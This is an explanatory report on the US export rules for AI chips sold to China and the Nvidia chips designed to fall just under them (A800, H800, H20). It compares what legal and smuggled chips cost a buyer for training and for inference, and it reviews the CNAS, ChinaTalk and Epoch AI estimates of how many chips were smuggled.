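# Legal Downgraded AI Chips and the Demand for Smuggled Ones

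## What were the A800, H800 and H20, and what did the rules forbid?

The A800, H800 and H20 are artificial intelligence (AI) chips that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the United States began to restrict exports of stronger ones in October 2022. Each was a near-threshold chip, meaning it fell just under the legal limit of its day, so Nvidia could ship it to China without a licence. Traders still smuggled stronger chips such as the A100 and H100 into China in breach of US export law, and dealers resold them to Chinese companies in what became a grey market.

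The legal and illegal trades in AI chips ran side by side for years. A company that can lawfully buy an H20 may have less reason to pay a smuggler for an H100, or it may buy both. Whether legal sales reduce smuggling matters for US policy towards China and for proposals for a global halt, an international agreement to stop the development of more capable AI. Governments would enforce a halt mainly by controlling AI chips, and might leave buyers with no weaker chip that they could legally own.

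### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, and its computing power is the number of operations it can complete per second. Its performance also depends on how much its memory holds, how fast the processor can read that memory (the memory bandwidth), and how fast its links carry data to other chips.

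Training, the process that builds a model, depends mainly on computing power and the links between chips. A developer feeds the model huge amounts of text in batches and adjusts the weights after each one. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations, so the speed of its arithmetic usually limits the speed of training. The work is also spread over hundreds or thousands of chips that must exchange results at every step, and slow links leave them idle. Memory also matters, though less. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) point out in *Whack-a-Chip* that splitting a model across chips adds communication that drastically slows training, and a chip with more memory lets the developer split the model less.

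Inference, the running of a finished model, depends far more on memory. The chip produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment it has to read through the model's weights again. If a model has 70 billion weights that fill 70 gigabytes (GB), the H20, which reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), needs about 17 thousandths of a second for one pass. The arithmetic for that pass, at roughly two operations per weight, takes less than one thousandth of a second, so most of the chip's computing power goes unused. The H100 has almost seven times as much computing power, but it would take longer than the H20 to finish the same pass because it reads memory at 3.35 TB/s.

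This is the simplest case, with one user and one answer. Computing power matters more when an operator serves many users together, because a single pass through the weights feeds many calculations. It also matters more while the chip processes a long prompt. But measured results show the effect of memory too. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same processor die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) as the H100 but larger and faster memory, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100. This manufacturer's benchmark is probably flattering, but the arithmetic also implies that the H200 should be faster.

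### The October 2022 limits, and the A800 and H800

The first limits came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export rules. Under its chip provisions, which took effect on 21 October 2022, an exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions together:

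- its operations per second (in trillions), multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more;
- its links to other chips carried 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.

A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers is exactly at the first limit. The Bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was effectively a ban for chips over both limits.

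Since both conditions had to hold, Nvidia needed to avoid only one. The A100, its leading chip of the previous generation, scored 4,992 on the first measure and had 600 GB/s links. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 GB/s, kept the computing power the same and sold the chip as the A800. It made the H800 the same way from the newer H100, which scored 15,832, more than three times the limit, and had 900 GB/s links. The H800 had the same computing power as the H100, but its links ran at 400 GB/s.

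These mild cuts barely affected inference on a single H800, but they slowed training somewhat whenever the chips exchanged data. Nvidia also removed nearly all of the H800's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs but AI work hardly uses. Lenovo Press, the computer maker's product documentation, lists 0.8 trillion such operations per second for the H800 card, against 34 trillion for the H200. The Bureau itself came to believe that chips of this kind could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in its explainer on the rules that followed.

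### The October 2023 limits, and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition that Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 around and replaced it with two measures.

Total processing performance (TPP) is close to the 2022 computing measure with the ambiguities removed. The exporter multiplies the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length, and uses whichever bit length gives the highest score. The count excludes the speed-up some chips get by skipping zeros, but data sheets often include it, which doubles the figure.

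Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The Bureau added it to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining a larger number of small data-centre chips. CSET suggests another reason is that density separates new designs from old ones, whereas a much lower TPP limit alone would also have covered old data-centre chips and gaming chips that officials did not want to control.

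For data-centre chips the two measures combine into three bands:

- **Full licence:** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Advance notice:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The exporter notifies the Bureau, which then has 25 days to object.
- **No licence under these limits:** everything below.

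The A800 and H800 both had a TPP above 4,800, which put them in the top band. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, fell into the lowest band. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,980 trillion for the H100. That gives the H20 a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the notice band. Nvidia built the H20 from the H100's large die, about 814 square millimetres, and the rule counts the whole die no matter how little of it is used. The H20's density is therefore about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

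Neither measure covered memory, and the rules no longer limited link speed. Nvidia therefore gave the H20 more and faster memory than the standard H100, with 96 GB instead of 80 GB. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the H20's link speed as 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculated before mass production began that one of the new China chips would outperform the H100 by over 20 per cent at running language models, roughly the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth.

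The October 2023 rule led to the H20, which was much worse than the H800 for training and at least as good for much inference. It could still train models. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent's own documentation named the H20 as the training chip for Hunyuan-Large, a language model the Chinese company released in November 2024. Tencent used software to work around the chip's limits, combining a model design that activates only part of the network for each input, 16-bit arithmetic, and a Microsoft library that spreads the model's data over many chips. This shows that a large company could train on H20s, but it is not a cheap way to train, because matching the raw arithmetic of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s. Gupta and colleagues also write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but this cannot refer to computing power, which is 15 per cent of the H100's according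 to the specifications.

### The chips compared

Analysts who add up a country's or a company's chips usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power. Here the conversion is a chip's TPP divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100s. Because the unit ignores memory, it understates what a stock of H20s can do in inference, and any comparison of smuggled with legal chips in H100e has the same bias.

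| Chip | TPP | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Legal status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 40 or 80 GB | up to 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Licence required since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 40 or 80 GB | up to 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | No licence needed until October 2023; required since |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Licence required since October 2022 |
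| H800 (plug-in card) | 12,104 | 0.76 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | No licence needed until October 2023; required since |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | No licence needed until April 2025; sales under licence from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Licence required from launch; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 180 GB | 7.7 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | Licence required from launch |
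| B300 | about 60,000 | 3.8 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | Licence required from launch |

The table's H800 figures are for the plug-in card, a lower-power format in which the H100 has the same TPP. The H800 module for large servers matches the H100's TPP of 15,832. For the B200, the first chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Lenovo Press lists links of 900 GB/s, which appears to count one direction only. The table counts both, as the 2022 rule did. The B300's score is based on 4-bit arithmetic. Comparing chips on 8-bit operations gives it a lower H100e figure.

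The gap between the legal chip and the best smuggled one widened. In mid-2023 a Chinese buyer could legally get an H800 with the H100's full computing power. Two years later the legal option was the H20, and Nvidia's most powerful chip had about 25 times the H20's TPP.

### When the legal outlets opened and closed

A near-threshold chip is one kind of legal outlet, meaning any lawful way for a restricted buyer to get computing power. The others are a licensed chip, a Chinese-made chip such as Huawei's Ascend series, and rented time in a data centre abroad. The main changes were these:

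- **October 2022:** The A100 and H100 need a licence; Nvidia introduces the A800 the next month and the H800 in 2023.
- **October 2023:** Sales of the A800 and H800 stop. The H20 replaces them in 2024.
- **April 2025:** The US government stops H20 sales.
- **July 2025:** It allows H20 sales again.
- **January 2026:** It begins to consider licences for the H200 case by case.

The official dates do not always match when the rules took effect in practice. The 2023 rule formally took effect on 17 November, but Nvidia told investors in late October that the government had ordered it to comply at once. In April 2025 officials left the published limits unchanged but notified Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, now needed a licence. Resuming sales took longer than stopping them. Nvidia announced the return of the H20 on 15 July 2025, but Wu, in *H20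 Back in the Chinese Market*, an analysis for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, expected no immediate shipments, because Nvidia had to restart its supply chain and wait behind a backlog of orders at its manufacturer, TSMC. President Trump announced the H200 opening on 8 December 2025, five weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put it into practice. Beijing also at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington allowed.

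The list omits overseas rental because the chip limits didn't forbid it. The 2023 rule stopped companies headquartered in China from buying restricted chips for their own data centres abroad without a licence. As CSET noted at the time, they could still rent the same chips from cloud providers based in the United States or most other countries.

### Selling a smuggled chip inside China

The US licence requirement covers exports, re-exports from a third country, and transfers within China. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells an H100 to a company in Beijing without a licence therefore breaks US law, even if someone else brought the chip into China years earlier. The sale does not break Chinese law, since China does not enforce US export rules and does not ban the resale of chips for lacking a US licence. Chinese customs law on declaring goods and paying duty applies separately to the person who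 brought the chip in.

US prosecutors can pursue people who ship chips from the United States or a cooperating country, but they have little power over a dealer who never leaves China. This is why the grey market is unusually visible for an illegal trade. Gupta and colleagues cite 2023 Reuters reporting on sellers ranging from individuals to entire marketplaces of restricted electronics. Because such sellers can quote prices openly, they leave evidence of demand that most smuggling does not.

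## Why would a legal, weaker chip reduce demand for a smuggled one?

Because dealers quote prices for smuggled chips openly, a Chinese company can compare a smuggled chip with a legal one much as it would compare any two suppliers. The legal chip reduces smuggling if it wins enough of these comparisons. The buyer compares the cost of getting a given amount of work done:

> cost per unit of useful work = (price + expected loss) ÷ performance on the buyer's task

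Expected loss is the average cost of what can go wrong. Officials may seize the chips, the seller may take the money and deliver nothing, or a chip may break and Nvidia will not repair it. Expected loss is close to zero for a legal chip. Performance means computing power to a buyer who trains models, and mostly memory bandwidth to one who runs them.

The buyer buys from the cheaper source. If the legal chip is cheaper but rationed, the buyer gets as many as it can and then adds smuggled chips, provided the extra computing is worth their price.

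### How much the buyer of a smuggled chip expects to lose

Seizure adds little to the buyer's expected loss because the smuggler usually bears the loss when officials catch a shipment on its way into China. The smuggler recovers that loss through the price of later shipments, so the price the buyer pays already includes it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that China's long history of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Fraud is a bigger worry. Traders in Shenzhen bring out the goods only after the customer has prepaid, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting from November 2026.

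Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that building data centres from smuggled products was a dead end because Nvidia would not support or repair them, as The Next Web (2026) reported. But Chinese firms do some of these repairs. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters article, reports around a dozen specialist repair companies, one of which fixed up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. That company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per chip, and a competitor charged about 10 per cent of the chip's original price.

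At the first firm's rates, repairing every chip in an eight-chip server once would cost 80,000 to 160,000 yuan, or 3 to 5 per cent of the roughly 3 million yuan that a server with eight smuggled B200s cost at the time. Newer chips may cost more to fix, and a broken server earns no revenue until it is repaired. Still, these figures don't support Nvidia's claim that using restricted chips without its support is a "nonstarter" economically.

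### An H20 against a smuggled B200 in mid-2025

In late July 2025, days after Washington allowed H20 sales again, industry sources told Reuters that a server with eight H20s would probably cost more than 1 million yuan (about $139,000). Traders put a server with eight smuggled B200s at more than 3 million yuan, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, put it at 3 to 3.5 million yuan. The table uses the lower figures and leaves out expected loss.

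| | Eight H20s, legal | Eight B200s, smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Server price | 1 million yuan | 3 million yuan |
| Computing power | 1.2 H100e | 18.2 H100e |
| Memory bandwidth | 32 TB/s | 62 TB/s |
| Price per H100e (training) | about 836,000 yuan | about 165,000 yuan |
| Price per TB/s (inference) | about 31,000 yuan | about 49,000 yuan |

The smuggled B200 is five times cheaper for training, while the legal H20 is about a third cheaper for inference. A company could therefore have good reason to buy H20s to run its chatbot and smuggled B200s to train its next model.

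The smuggled server would have to cost about 15 million yuan before the H20 matched it for training. A buyer who prepaid 3 million yuan per server would have to lose four payments out of five to fraud before its average cost per delivered server rose that high. The H20 also costs more per H100e, even without the rest of its server. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by the American research institute Epoch AI, values China's H20 imports before the ban at almost $18 billion for about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $82,000 per H100e. The smuggled B200 server costs about $23,000 per H100e, including the rest of the machine.

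Even this makes the H20 look better than it is. It takes 15 H20 servers to match the arithmetic performance of one B200 server, and spreading a model over so many machines slows training further. In *H200*, an essay on past control failures, Lewis recalls that buyers in the 1990s got around a US performance limit by combining weaker chips that they could import freely. A company could do the same with H20s, but it would pay about five times as much as a buyer of smuggled chips.

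The inference result is much less secure. The H20 beats the B200 only if an H20 server costs less than about 1.56 million yuan, and both prices in the table are minimums. When the H20 went on sale in early 2024, distributors asked 1.4 million yuan for an eight-chip server, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. At that price, the H20 would beat the B200 by only about 10 per cent.

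The H20's cost advantage in inference also depends on how much of the job is arithmetic. Suppose a job takes an H20 server 100 hours, and arithmetic limits its speed for 41 of those hours and memory bandwidth for the other 59. A B200 server has 15.2 times the computing power and 1.9 times the bandwidth, so it needs 2.7 hours for the arithmetic and about 30.6 for the rest. It finishes in a third of the time but costs three times as much, so the cost per job is the same. If arithmetic takes up more than about 40 per cent of the H20's time, the smuggled B200 is cheaper for inference too. If the H20 server costs 1.4 million yuan, that threshold falls to about 12 per cent.

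For simpler kinds of inference, though, the legal chip was a good purchase, and even opponents of selling it agreed. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* opposes the sales because the H20's price-performance ratio makes it ideal for serving AI to millions of users.

### When a legal chip displaces smuggled ones

The formula can be rearranged to show when the legal chip wins. If the legal chip's own expected loss is close to zero, it is cheaper when

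> smuggled performance ÷ legal performance < (smuggled price + expected loss) ÷ legal price

A legal, weaker chip is the better value when the quality gap for the buyer's task is smaller than how many times more the smuggled chip costs. In mid-2025 the smuggled B200 cost about three times as much as the H20. The quality gap was 1.9 for inference and 15.2 for training, so the H20 was the better value only for inference.

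A legal chip therefore displaces a smuggled one only when the gap in quality is small relative to the gap in price. The H800 met this condition easily. An eight-chip H800 server cost about 2 million yuan at launch, or 250,000 yuan per H100e if it used the full-power module. A smuggled H100 had faster links but no more computing power, so few buyers had reason to pay much more for one. When the H20 replaced the H800, the price of legal computing power rose to about 1.17 million yuan per H100e at the early 2024 server price. The October 2023 rule therefore made legal computing power nearly five times as expensive for training, which made smuggled chips more attractive to anyone who trained models.

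The gap can also be small when the legal chip is much slower, provided its price is proportionally lower. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) examined the B30A, a chip planned for China that reportedly had half the B300's performance at half its price. Eight-chip B300 servers sold for about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China in 2026, according to Reuters sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. At half the US price, a B30A server would have cost $275,000, so the smuggled B300 would have cost 3.6 times as much for twice the performance. The B30A would have been the better value for training as well as inference. The Trump administration decided not to allow it in November 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025).

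Legal supply must also be large enough to replace smuggled chips. The H200 comes much closer to the best smuggled chips than the H20 does. A B200 has 2.3 times the H200's computing power and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth. Based on performance alone, the licences available since January 2026 should have drawn training buyers away from smugglers, but few H200s have reached China. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, wrote in CSIS's *Export Controls* that Nvidia reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term because the US and Chinese governments were both restricting them. Only the H800 was both good for training and freely available, as the H20 was on sale in large numbers but was poor for training.

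Some buyers cannot get the chips legally. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified that the bureau had refused some H200 orders and made buyers agree to inspections. His testimony is described in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. A company that fears inspection will find the legal chip less attractive. Chinese tenders show that the government and the military have bought banned Nvidia chips, and legal sales to private companies would do little to reduce their demand.

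Finally, breaking the rules has to cost something, and buyers in China pay most of this cost through the smuggler's price. DIGITIMES put the markup on the B200 server at 50 per cent over the standard price, which implies a standard price of 2 million yuan or a little more. At 2 million yuan, the B200 would cost about 32,500 yuan per TB/s, almost the same as the H20. So most of the H20's advantage for inference came from the smuggling premium.

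Much stricter enforcement could raise the price of smuggled chips enough to make a weak legal chip competitive even for training. By November 2026 a trader in Shenzhen was quoting 20 million yuan for a server with eight smuggled B300s, according to The Insider. That was 20 times the mid-2025 price of an H20 server, for about 25 times the TPP. If the price of the smuggled server rose a few more times, a company that could still buy H20s at the old price would do better to train on them.

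### Why legal sales might leave smuggling unchanged

The main argument against legal chips displacing smuggled ones is that Chinese buyers want all the computing power they can get. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Chinese demand "insatiable" and says that approving the H200 will probably not curb smuggling. It predicts that smugglers would move on to better models, or bring in more H100s and H200s once legal sales hit their cap. FDD similarly described legal H200 sales as supplementing China's smuggling operations.

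There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that Chinese developers consistently name the shortage of AI chips as their main constraint. But legal sales can still reduce demand for smuggled chips during a shortage. Suppose a company would buy 1,000 units of computing at the smuggled price, and it can get 600 of them legally for less. It buys the other 400 from smugglers. If the legal source closes, it wants all 1,000 from smugglers, so the legal chips reduce its demand for smuggled ones by 600 units.

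Legal sales leave the volume of smuggling unchanged only if smugglers were already selling everything they could obtain. If Chinese buyers want 10,000 chips and smugglers can deliver only 400, the smugglers will sell 400 whether or not another 600 are available legally. Ending legal sales would then raise the price of smuggled chips. Higher prices may attract more smugglers, so the volume could still rise after some months. The claim that demand is "insatiable" is therefore a claim about how limited smugglers' supply is, and legal sales can affect the price of smuggled chips even when they don't change the number sold.

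The trader in Shenzhen told the Washington Post that prices rise when US authorities or Nvidia restrict supply, but that demand becomes very low beyond a certain point. He expected this to hurt his business.

By mid-2026, Nvidia had tightened its checks on Asian customers. Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, a Vietnamese summary of Financial Times reporting, quotes a Chinese technology executive as saying that domestic suppliers had sold out as a result, even of low-end chips that nobody had wanted before. This fits the view that buyers take all the computing they can get. It also suggests that some buyers turn to weaker chips when strong ones become scarce, and legal, weaker chips can displace smuggled ones only if buyers are willing to do this.

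The argument that legal sales don't matter is stronger for training. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US government by the developer of the Claude models, describes leading Chinese laboratories as forced to stockpile and smuggle American chips to stay near the frontier. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy H20s legally for more than a year. Anthropic supported the April 2025 ban on the H20 and expected China to keep evading controls through third countries regardless. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Chinese companies were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). They obtain these chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. For training, a B200 rented in Malaysia is a much closer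 substitute for a smuggled one than an H20 is.

### Whether legal sales could increase smuggling

Legal chips could also make smuggled ones more useful. Both run on Nvidia's software, so a company that buys H20s trains engineers who can also operate B200s, and repair shops that service one chip can service the other. In the formula, this lowers the smuggled chip's expected loss and raises its performance in practice.

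Nvidia and others argue that legal sales keep Chinese developers from switching completely to rivals such as Huawei, according to a Reuters report, *Nvidia GPUs Made for China Was Key US Bargaining Chip*. If the sales do keep developers on Nvidia's software, they also preserve the market for smuggled Nvidia chips, though Nvidia does not draw this conclusion.

The effect is probably small in the short run. Repairs add only a few per cent to the cost of a smuggled B200, so a better repair trade cannot change much for a buyer who saves four-fifths of the cost of training. The repair trade also does not depend on the H20. The firm that fixes 500 AI chips a month had spent 15 years repairing gaming cards, and most of the AI chips it repairs are H100s.

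The software effect may matter more over several years. Anthropic's submission cites an assessment, reportedly by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that Chinese chips and software were years away from being a viable alternative. Chinese engineers will therefore know Nvidia's tools for some time even if legal sales stop. A long halt in sales might eventually move enough of them to Huawei's chips to reduce demand for smuggled Nvidia ones, but until then smugglers would have more customers.

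### Who has made the case for displacement

Hardly anyone has argued outright in print that the United States should sell China weaker chips to reduce smuggling. US officials who defended the sales wanted to take customers from Huawei. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) that selling less advanced chips could "deprive Huawei" of part of the market. Kevin Hassett, another White House adviser, said in California Insider's *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism* that cutting China off would increase demand for Chinese chips. The Washington Examiner listed three arguments from supporters of wider sales, and reducing smuggling was not among them. Supporters say that the US would still have better chips, that controls have already failed, and that China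 should stay dependent on American technology.

Nvidia came closest to arguing that legal sales reduce smuggling in August 2025, when it wrote on social media that the H20 controls "didn't slow China", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* reported. The post linked to a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by Aaron Ginn, who wrote that Chinese companies had smuggled about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia amplifies op-ed claiming H20 export ban failed* took this to imply that demand had moved outside normal trade. Ginn, however, argued that export controls do not work. The three-month total also cannot show that demand shifted without a comparable total from before the ban.

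In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang presented smuggling as a matter for compliance staff, detection technology and cooperation with the government. He did not argue that legal sales would reduce it, although the testimony was an obvious occasion to do so. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also treated smuggling as an enforcement problem, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Nvidia may have left the argument out because making it would require conceding that smuggling happens on a large scale.

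Epoch AI, a research group that doesn't sell chips, wrote that the April 2025 ban on the H20 "incentivized smuggling" and that lifting the ban appeared to reduce demand for grey-market chips. It added that the demand may have returned once Beijing restricted H20 imports, but that the evidence on this was unclear.

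## How much was smuggled while the legal chips were on sale, and who bought it?

Chinese companies could legally buy a near-threshold chip for all but a few months between October 2022 and the H20 ban of April 2025. Smugglers brought in very few chips during the first year and probably more than 100,000 in 2024. The increase began around the end of 2023, when the much weaker H20 replaced the H800.

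### Little smuggling in 2023

In October 2023, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* estimated that hundreds, or plausibly low thousands, of restricted chips would enter China that year. The evidence was thin, including reports of dealers in Shenzhen with small quantities and a video on Chinese social media of someone with four H100s. CNAS thought independent entrepreneurs were behind most of the trade. The same month, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the think tank IAPS, also described smuggling as happening only "to a limited extent".

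Later evidence has not changed this picture much. In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a US House committee, Allen (2025) wrote that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told Gregory Allen, who directs an AI research centre at CSIS, that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

Some of the chips on the grey market in 2023 may not have been smuggled. Reporters mostly found A100s, in batches of a few dozen, and CNAS pointed out in 2025 that Chinese buyers could have stockpiled these before the October 2022 ban. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the ban. Dealers could have been selling those second-hand.

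Far more chips were sold legally than smuggled. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 rule stopped the sales. Even if smugglers brought in 3,000 chips in 2023, that would be little more than 1 per cent of the number sold legally.

The H800 was legal and had the H100's computing power, which helps explain why few buyers turned to smugglers. But legal supply fell well short of demand. CNAS reported in October 2023 that prices had risen dramatically and that new orders for near-threshold chips would take more than half a year to arrive. That wait gave companies a reason to consider smuggled chips. Smugglers probably could not have supplied many of them, because H100s were scarce everywhere. Allen notes that a shortage of manufacturing capacity at TSMC held back Nvidia's growth.

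### What reporters found in 2024

In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many had a few dozen chips to sell each month. That summer, The New York Times also found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

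The Information, a technology news site, reported the largest deals. In one, a company in eastern China ordered servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Allen writes that the site interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS describes the same article more cautiously, saying that it was based on interviews with eight smugglers and covered several large cases.

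CNAS also searched three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives roughly 98,000 chips, the basis for CNAS's estimate of about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake. Different sellers may also have advertised the same chips. A Chinese start-up founder had separately told the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country.

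### How CNAS made its estimate

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every total comes from a model. In June 2025, CNAS built the first widely used model, which covers 2024. CNAS describes two ways of smuggling at scale.

In the first, many small vendors each sell some chips. CNAS started with the Wall Street Journal's count of 70 distributors, which was close to what its own search found, and assumed the true number could be roughly half or double, for a range of 38 to 150 vendors. It then assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. To estimate the range of possible totals, it repeatedly drew a random value from each range and multiplied the two. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year.

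In the second, a few real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and pass some of them on. CNAS assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. The middle values of these ranges give about 65,000 diverted chips a year. CNAS thought it 75 per cent likely that only the small vendors mattered in 2024, 20 per cent likely that both routes did, and 5 per cent likely that the whole framework was wrong.

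The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The weakest input is the sales per vendor. In CNAS's tally of news reports, the average was only about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of the range it used. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips. CNAS set the range higher because single deals had reached 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because reporters may have missed bigger operations. The higher range is reasonable, but most of the 140,000 depends on it. CNAS also warned that it had concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated the difficulties.

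In a model for CNAS in October 2023, the same two researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median was 11 times as high. The press investigations had come out in between, so the model's estimate depends heavily on what reporters happen to find.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled in two ways, once from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers in China. It then combined the two estimates.

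The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases in indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the computing power. Epoch AI then made three adjustments:

- It assumed that the reporting was about 80 per cent accurate.
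- It allowed for chips in each case that may have left the supply chain without reaching China.
- It divided by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Its median was about 25 per cent.

Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Multiplying the listed cases by 0.8 and dividing by a detection rate of 0.25 gives about 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI also allows for chips that never arrived, which lowers its median to 530,000. It considered detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent (a note to the study gives 10 to 60), and the total at 10 per cent is eight times the total at 80. It chose 25 per cent because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It expected a higher rate than for drugs, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Epoch AI accepts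 that the evidence is not enough to determine the rate.

Epoch AI adapted CNAS's vendor method for its resale estimate. It let sales vary between vendors, widened the range for the number of vendors in 2025 to 20–200, and raised the ceiling on sales per vendor for the months of the H20 ban. It also assumed that reporters can find the dealers who handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, and scaled up the total to cover the rest. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

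Epoch AI's blend of the two has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It compares its results with the other estimates as follows (the ranges in brackets are also 90 per cent ranges):

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | | |
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
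| Cumulative | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| **H100e** | | | |
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Cumulative | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

ChinaTalk modeled only 2025 itself and used CNAS's figure for 2024. It counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, although Epoch AI puts them at 103,000 H100e because some were A100s. ChinaTalk's cumulative total is therefore higher than the yearly figures in the table suggest.

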